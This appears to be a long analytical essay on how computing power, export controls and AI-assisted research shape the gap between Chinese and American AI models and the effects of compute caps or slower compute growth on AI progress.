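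Other measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing Chinese and US models because nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports one such comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. The AI Futures Project's figure is a judgement, and the group has not published a calculation behind it.

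| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | Open and closed models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV | Open and closed models, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
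| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AI Futures Project | Overall judgement, 2026 | 4 to 8 |

The lag has probably narrowed. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier. In spring 2026 the evidence was still mixed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's results as a widening gap, but noted that an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, showed a steady one. Most estimates of the lag since then are lower.

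But the difference in ability has hardly changed. At the end of 2025 the best American model led the best Chinese one by about nine points on Epoch AI's index, and since January the best closed models have led open ones by an average of eight. If those figures are comparable, the lag in months has shrunk mainly because American models now improve faster, so they gain the same number of points in less time. Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3*, about the model that Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, released in July 2026. His median guess was that it was six months behind, fewer than before, but he thought each month now represented more progress.

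The measured gap between Chinese and US models depends heavily on the test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. In CAISI's tests, it solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics set, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but scored 44% on a private software test where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public rankings also go out of date quickly. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that Kimi K3 could cut the gap to weeks. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

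Stanford University's 2026 AI Index went further and declared the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7%, Business Today (2026) reports. But that figure is a difference in score, and even a small difference can take months to make up. All these comparisons also use released models, so they miss any lead American companies have in unreleased ones, such as the model OpenAI held back in September.

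### What Chinese developers say about chips

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it had less training compute. Moonshot's staff told Reddit users in late 2025 that they trained on H800s and that American labs had more and better chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers used up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. These companies have some reason to stress the shortage, since it makes their results look more impressive, but the estimates of their compute support their claims.

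Liang was more specific in a private meeting with investors in July 2026, a transcript of which leaked. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), he said DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models, but estimates that for training, one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips.

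Chinese labs have adopted several methods that save compute:

- They build "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a small part of the network for each fragment of text. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 104 billion at a time.
- DeepSeek trains with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and computing than longer ones.
- Sparse attention lets a model examine only part of a long text at each step.

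Cunningham estimates that the final training run for Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, had disclosed using. That is only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released more than three years earlier. Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The run would have needed about 33 times as much compute if LongCat had used all its parameters for every token.

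LongCat is well short of the frontier, but it is good evidence that China can complete a large training run without Nvidia chips. Training without them takes longer, however. Cunningham calculates that a run the size of Kimi K3's would take about seven weeks on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, but could in theory take about five days on the same number of Nvidia GB300s. The final run may be a fifth or less of the whole project, so the chip shortage probably limits experiments more than the final run.

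American labs can use the same efficiency methods, and Google researchers developed much of the mixture-of-experts approach. These methods therefore help Chinese labs stay competitive, but they narrow the gap only when American labs are slower to adopt them.

### Why so few months

Part of the answer is arithmetic. In the invented example from the first section, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A lab with a seventh of the leader's compute and equally good methods would reach each level of capability about nine months after the leader:

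log 7 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.78 years

A lab with a seventeenth of the leader's compute would be nearly 14 months behind. When compute and methods improve this quickly, even a large shortage causes only a fairly short delay, as long as the lab's compute grows as fast as the leader's.

Chinese labs get equally good methods from far fewer experiments mostly because, like Ai2, they don't have to discover everything themselves. Google published the transformer, so researchers everywhere could use it. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret when it announced the model in September 2024, but the announcement showed that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek developed its own version and released R1 four months later.

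Chinese labs also train on American models' answers, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, said that Chinese developers had done this in an "aggressive, malicious and targeted" way, The Korea Times reports. A model trained this way may do well on the kinds of question its developers thought to ask and worse on the rest, which would help explain why Chinese models do better on familiar benchmarks than on private tests. Distillation may also explain an unusually large gap in hacking skills between Chinese and American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a British and American test on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

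Restricted chips have also reached China despite the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a discrepancy that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the controls are meant to deny them.

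Finally, some labs had stockpiled chips. The hedge fund that created DeepSeek had acquired about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Chinese labs' results in the first two or three years of the controls therefore came partly from chips acquired before they were restricted.

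### If American labs stopped

Copying also affects how long the American lead would last if American labs stopped. The AI Futures Project puts the "raw" lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after a complete American halt, because Chinese labs rely so heavily on copying. They would therefore cover the gap at roughly half the speed American labs had. At first they could still learn from American models already on the market, but as they got closer to the point where the Americans had stopped, they would have less left to copy and would depend more on their own experiments.

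This is a guess, though a reasonable one. An economist's model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) attributes 81% of the follower's initial progress to copying, but Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's figures, so it is not independent evidence for them. The year could be shorter if Chinese labs steal American models, or longer if they can't rent enough chips.

The delay to transformative AI can differ from the time China needs to catch up. Suppose American labs stop for good when they are two years away from transformative AI, and China needs one year to reach the same point. If China then proceeds at the old American speed, transformative AI arrives one year late. At half that speed, the remaining work takes four years instead of two, and transformative AI arrives three years late. The AI Futures Project expects a delay of about a year at most in practice, because it assumes that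 the United States would speed up again rather than let China take the lead.

### A limit with no leader to copy

Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Chinese labs are now four to eight months behind American ones, so the controls have so far delayed them by roughly that much at most, unless they would otherwise have taken the lead. The true effect is probably smaller, because American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

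The controls had even less effect on the rest of the world. They mostly changed who got the chips, because advanced chips were in short supply and many of those that China couldn't buy went to other customers, including the leading American labs. The controls have therefore probably not delayed transformative AI so far, and may have brought it slightly closer.

Under a limit that applied to every country, no lab could get methods from a better-equipped competitor. The record of Chinese labs, like Ai2's, mainly shows how few resources a lab needs to repeat someone else's result, not how long the first discovery would take with the same chips. For an equal cut in compute, a worldwide limit should therefore cause a longer delay than the Chinese lag suggests. How much longer depends on how many experiments the discoveries need, and we can't determine that number from the Chinese case.

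The Chinese case offers some evidence that researchers would partly make up for the loss of compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot found ways to save compute when they were short of chips, and labs under a worldwide limit would have the same incentive to do so. They would also have the same incentive to cheat. Smuggled chips made up perhaps a third of China's compute, even with a government trying to stop them. But Nvidia was making millions of chips a year for other buyers, so chips were easier to divert than they would be if production had stopped.

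The case also provides little evidence about the effects of a freeze on compute. China's stock of chips kept growing, so its labs had more compute each year, though still less than their rivals. The November 2026 rule may provide a harder test. If Chinese labs lose most of their rented chips while Huawei's output remains small, their compute could grow much more slowly in 2027, and the lag should then lengthen unless copying makes up the difference.

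## The faster progress of 2026 and how much of it came from computing power

Unlike their Chinese competitors, the leading American labs have nobody ahead of them to copy, so their record is better evidence of how much compute new discoveries take. In late 2026 two of them published unusually detailed figures about their progress. Their models had improved much faster than before, but Anthropic had trained most of its new models with less compute than outsiders assumed. The size of a single training run now seems to explain little of the progress, and the chips that labs use for other work may explain much more.

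### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a test passage, with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

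In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this number for the company's models since GPT-3.5. The test passages came from OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 40% to 47%.

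Most of that fall came in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure compares a good year for pretraining with several poor ones, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's models as a whole improved seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens after GPT-4, which affects the score, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve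 is an artefact. The change of tokens could have hidden some progress around 2024, but it can't explain the fall in loss in 2026 if all the recent models use the newer system.

A rough conversion gives some idea of how much effective compute the improvement represents. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute:

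(0.91 ÷ 0.76)^(1 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 37

The rule was fitted to general text rather than code, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test, so the true figure could easily be half or double this. OpenAI also hasn't published how much of the increase came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI doing the research, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

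### Anthropic's small training runs

Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve. He argued that loss leaves out too much because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, and compared it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below are for OpenAI's models and come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an account of the article by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

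| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest score. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

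Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with considerably fewer. Anthropic clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). OpenAI probably used more than that for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Anthropic therefore built much better models more than a year later with no more training compute, so better methods must account for the difference.

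Some models may be exceptions, however. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic used more than 10²⁶ operations for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. If so, the best models still needed the largest training runs, and smaller models may owe part of their ability to those runs, since developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones.

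### How much of the acceleration is left for chips

METR researchers had already spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, and this estimate moved several forecasts earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and its uncertainty range runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic's unreleased models are excluded, one could still argue that the rate had stayed the same apart from a single jump.

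METR thinks that AI itself caused most of the acceleration, possibly 80% of it. It is also convinced that a faster build-up of training compute did not cause the acceleration, as stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reports. If training compute grew fourfold in each period, it still contributed as much to progress in 2026 as before, but it can't explain why progress was faster.

Older estimates of how fast algorithms and computing power improved show roughly how much of the progress to attribute to chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year (plausible range 1.8 to 5.3). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models that had taken different tests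 on a common scale, and so could measure more recent progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting estimate as about sixfold a year, and puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fourfold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (Redwood Research, 2025) cites a similar figure for compute growth, 4.5-fold.

Growth factors multiply, so each one's share of the total is calculated from its logarithm. If compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved threefold, methods contributed 44% of the growth in effective compute. If methods improved sixfold, they contributed 56%. So before the acceleration, larger training runs and better methods each contributed roughly half of the progress.

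Suppose total progress doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate. Compute would still contribute half a unit, so methods would have to contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. Compute would then account for a quarter of the progress. Across METR's full range, compute's share is about 17% to 38%. It would be even lower if Anthropic's training runs have stopped growing fourfold a year, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests.

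METR's evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the material that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. OpenAI gives AI a smaller role in its own acceleration. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different companies and measures.

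The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, at a time when AI did little research on its own. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that labs also began to use much more compute for running models at about that time, so the improvement in methods depended partly on chips.

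### The compute behind better methods

The one-quarter figure covers only the direct contribution of larger training runs. It leaves out the chips that labs used to find the better methods, which are most of their chips.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top speed. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price, that costs about $140 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Even if half of this went to serving customers, the run would use less than 3% of one quarter's research compute. The company can do many such runs, or thousands of smaller experiments, for every model it releases.

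OpenAI made a similar choice in 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) attributes this partly to ways of improving models that need less compute and partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, the next step in the old pattern, would have occupied around half of them for three months, when OpenAI needed them for its customers and experiments. A small final run can therefore indicate that compute is scarce rather than unimportant. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish still regards compute as an important basis of AI research.

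Some methods also work only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, which they assessed from published work, added less than another factor of ten. Most of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with training compute.

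The difference matters for a freeze on compute. A 22,000-fold gain in eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, but a hundredfold gain is only 1.5-fold. In the first section's invented example, a company needs 1,728 times as much effective compute. With training compute frozen, it would wait 6.8 years if methods improved threefold a year, but 18 years if they improved only 1.5-fold a year. The 18-year estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a freeze today would leave labs with very large computers, on which many scale-dependent methods already work well. But it is a good reason not to assume that methods would keep improving at their historical rate.

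Progress on fixed hardware can also be fast. Since May 2024, volunteers in a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. However, experiments cost very little because the model is tiny, and some of the improvements may not work on other tasks. METR estimates that a 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 of human labour, most of it spent on ideas that fail. When METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, the best two achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. Those were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the developers of both have since released stronger models.

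### Whether AI researchers can replace chips

If AI does the research, better software also means more and better researchers on the same chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has made the best-known case that this could lead to a software-only singularity. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling in efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the research problems get harder, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, while if *r* is below 1, each takes longer.

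If the first doubling takes four months and *r* is 1.2, the next two take about 3.6 and 3.2 months, and the pace keeps rising until something else limits it. If *r* is 0.7 instead, the next two take 5.4 and 7.2 months. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that *r* was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so they considered a runaway more likely than not but far from certain.

The main objection is that researchers need chips to run experiments. A thousand times as many AI researchers might produce a thousand times as many ideas but be unable to test most of them. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, the stock of chips limits progress no matter how much labour is added. For example, if the two inputs start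 out equally important and σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research output.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the labs' mix of people and chips changed as chips got cheaper relative to salaries. Their baseline model gave a σ of about 2.6. At that value, a thousandfold increase in research labour on the same chips would raise research output more than 300-fold, again if both inputs start out equally important. Their other model gave a σ of roughly zero, which means the extra labour would add little or nothing.

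The two models disagree because they measure compute differently. The baseline model counts operations. Computing became much cheaper and labs bought far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if chips can replace people. The "frontier experiments" model counts how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its best models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, yet labs didn't hire many more people per experiment, which suggests that research needs people and experiments in fixed proportions. Data from four labs over ten years can't settle which model is right. That depends on whether researchers need experiments at nearly full scale.

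Gundlach's results suggest that some discoveries need large computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for such an explosion, but only slightly. Someone who measures ten years of progress on today's large computers credits researchers with gains that only appeared because the computers grew. Davidson argues that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and their computers grow little in that time, so their figures contain little of this error. This is a guess about how the companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would test it.

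AI could also reduce the number of experiments that research needs. If AI systems chose experiments well enough to get the same results with half the compute, a lab would gain as much as it would from doubling the chips it uses for experiments.

The figures from inside Anthropic fit a moderate version of the bottleneck argument. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude's share was below 1% in February 2026 and had reached 26% by August. By July, contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI, and a calculation in METR's *Notes* implies that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Yet the company's overall progress only about doubled. A shortage of compute for experiments, the need for human review, or the low value of much of the extra code could explain the gap, and the redacted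 analysis might show which.

If Anthropic's compute grew about fourfold a year while the size of its frontier models hardly changed, the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run also grew about fourfold a year. Under Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, this alone would permit much faster progress. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI may therefore have depended on chips that were free for experiments because Anthropic didn't use them for a giant training run.

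### Capping one run or all research compute

Anthropic could still have trained most of its 2026 models under a cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run. Since June, it has proposed that safety rules apply from 10²⁵ operations, though as a threshold for oversight rather than a ban.

A lower cap would have some effect, but labs could work around it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's two objections to a limit on pretraining. Labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the time to find better training methods. A cap on the two stages combined would address the first objection, but it would not limit the search for better methods and might speed it up by freeing chips for experiments.

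If methods improved sixfold a year in the invented example, a permanent freeze on the size of training runs would lengthen the wait from 2.3 years to 4.2. That delay is about half as long as the one with threefold improvement. It would be shorter for a lab that had already stopped enlarging its runs, and longer if important new methods worked only in runs larger than the freeze allowed.

A cap on all research compute would be much harder to avoid, because it would cover experiments as well as training. It would also limit AI researchers, since they run on chips too. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working simultaneously on its most-used internal platform. Once AI does all the research, halving research compute also halves the number of AI researchers, at least until their software improves. A lab then can't replace the missing chips with labour, because its labour needs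 the same chips, so a proportional cut would slow research substantially whichever estimate of σ is right.

If research compute were frozen at its current level, better software would still let the same chips run more AI researchers, and whether progress sped up or stalled would depend on the disputed values of *r* and σ. To enforce the freeze, a government would need to know how a company divides its chips among customers, experiments and training, which is harder than counting the operations in one large job. Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind. In one week of July 2026, it used about 6% of its research compute for safety work.

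## If computing power grows more slowly

Growth in compute could slow even if no government limits it. The leading labs have been increasing their compute several-fold each year, and they can't do so for long unless AI brings in far more revenue than it does today. Such a slowdown would affect every developer, so no lab could make up for it by copying a better-equipped rival. In the most explicit model of this slowdown, some milestones arrive several years later. But AI improved faster in 2026 than that model predicted, probably in part because its equations leave something out.

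### Why growth may slow on its own

Bigger investments take longer to carry out. A lab can rent a thousand chips within days, but for a hundred million, someone has to build a factory first. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year of lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it.

| Lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
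|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | An upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times would matter less if investors paid for a thousandfold increase in computing power all at once. The economic model GATE implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, a result Edelman and Ho consider dubious. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for one increase, see what the new models earn, and only then decide about the next. Each round takes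 longer than the last.

In 2025 OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Edelman and Ho think longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Suppose each round of investment multiplies compute by 2.2 and the first round takes a year. Each later round then takes about four months longer than the one before. Reaching a trillion dollars' worth takes a little over five rounds, or about nine years instead of five.

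The estimate could be too pessimistic. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects typically take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, a government could pay for everything up front, and AI might speed up construction. Edelman and Ho think lead times might grow only half as fast as they estimate, but they still expect a slowdown.

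The slowdown had not appeared by the end of 2026. If its spending on compute had grown 2.2-fold, OpenAI would have spent about $33 billion that year, but it expected to spend about $50 billion. This is weak evidence against the argument, because lead times limit the world's supply of chips more than they limit any one lab's share of it.

Money also limits how fast computing power can grow. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling every year, it would pass $1 trillion in 2029, close to 1% of the world's economic output. Four more years of tripling would bring it to $81 trillion, most of the world's current annual output. Lenders and shareholders can cover the gap between spending and revenue for a while, but they will want revenue to catch up. OpenAI's plans seem to include a slowdown. If its $856 billion compute target covers the years from 2026 to 2030, its spending would grow only about 1.6-fold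 a year after 2026.

Electricity and chip manufacturing could become obstacles around the same time. According to estimates from early 2025, AI chips would use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028 even if sales stayed level, so another tenfold increase would take over 40%. TSMC could fairly easily make five times as many AI chips by using capacity that was going to mobile phones at the time, but making fifty times as many would be very hard.

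The signs of financial strain in 2026 were mixed. OpenAI was still spending far more than it earned. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the stock market fell so far in late November that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. But Anthropic had raised $81 billion from investors about a week earlier, so a shortage of capital was not yet holding back the leading labs.

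### AGI by 2030, or a long wait

Many forecasters conclude that either AGI arrives by about 2030 or progress slows considerably. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has based this argument on the cost of training runs. The largest run in 2020 cost perhaps $3–5 million, and the largest run five years later cost about 300 times as much. Another 300-fold increase would bring the cost to around $500 billion in 2030, which even the largest technology companies could not afford. Anthropic's small training runs in 2026 weaken this version of the argument, since labs evidently don't need to make each run hundreds of times larger. But labs' total spending on compute is growing at a similarly unsustainable rate, so the conclusion may still be right.

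A slowdown delays only the milestones due after it begins, and it delays the later ones more. In the invented example from the first section, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Suppose growth drops to threefold a year at the end of 2030. A milestone due at the end of 2029 still arrives on time. One due at the end of 2032 arrives two and a half years late, in mid-2035, and one due at the end of 2036 arrives in 2044. If AI hasn't automated its own research by the time compute growth slows, it becomes less likely to do so in any given year afterwards.

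Older forecasts of transformative AI also treated spending as an input. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast assumed that developers would spend about $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years until it leveled off at 1% of the richest country's GDP. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, investment grows faster once AI's economic value becomes clear, and AI then speeds up the design of chips and software. Lower spending figures can represent an investment slump in either model, but both predate good data linking compute to the work AI can do.

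### METR's time-horizon trend

The best-known data of this kind comes from METR, which gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish several times faster than people.

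From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it slightly more than tripled each year. The table's figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from the newsletter Faster, Please! (*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*), and the other figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
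|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours |

The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 to 66 hours, which is so wide because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. In a May 2026 notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. METR also had to estimate how long most of the longest tasks take humans, because it lacked real times. The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

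### How slower compute growth slows the trend

Compute grew exponentially over the same years as the time horizon, and Whitfill and colleagues built their model to show how one could depend on the other. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute for training, E the compute for experiments and A the efficiency of the methods. The horizon depends on effective compute, A × C. Since both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates, the authors infer that the relation is a power law:

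Y ∝ (A × C)^γ

They estimate γ at about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

The efficiency of methods comes from a standard equation in the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which methods improve, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If a lab's experimental compute grows quickly while its methods do not improve, this ratio rises, and so does the growth rate of methods. That rate keeps rising until A^β grows as fast as E^λ, after which it is λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If compute is growing as fast as it has been, half of this adjustment happens within months.

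An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, which means that methods improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. Compute therefore counts about twice, once by making training runs larger and once by paying for the experiments that improve methods. Putting the two equations together gives:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

If training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research compute, the proportional rule used earlier to estimate how late a donations-only OpenAI would have been applies here too. If compute grows half as fast (twofold a year rather than fourfold, for example), the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from ten-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, requires four doublings, which would take 56 months instead of 28.

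### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that AI systems built with the same methods but different amounts of compute will fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both on logarithmic scales, and that the slope will be the same for every set of methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models that come in several sizes. Using 30 data points from several benchmarks, they let each combination of family and benchmark start from its own level. One shared slope then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

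The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest version with too little text for its size. The paper therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount needed to reach the same pretraining loss with the best balance of model size and text. The shared slope then explained 94.9% of the variation.

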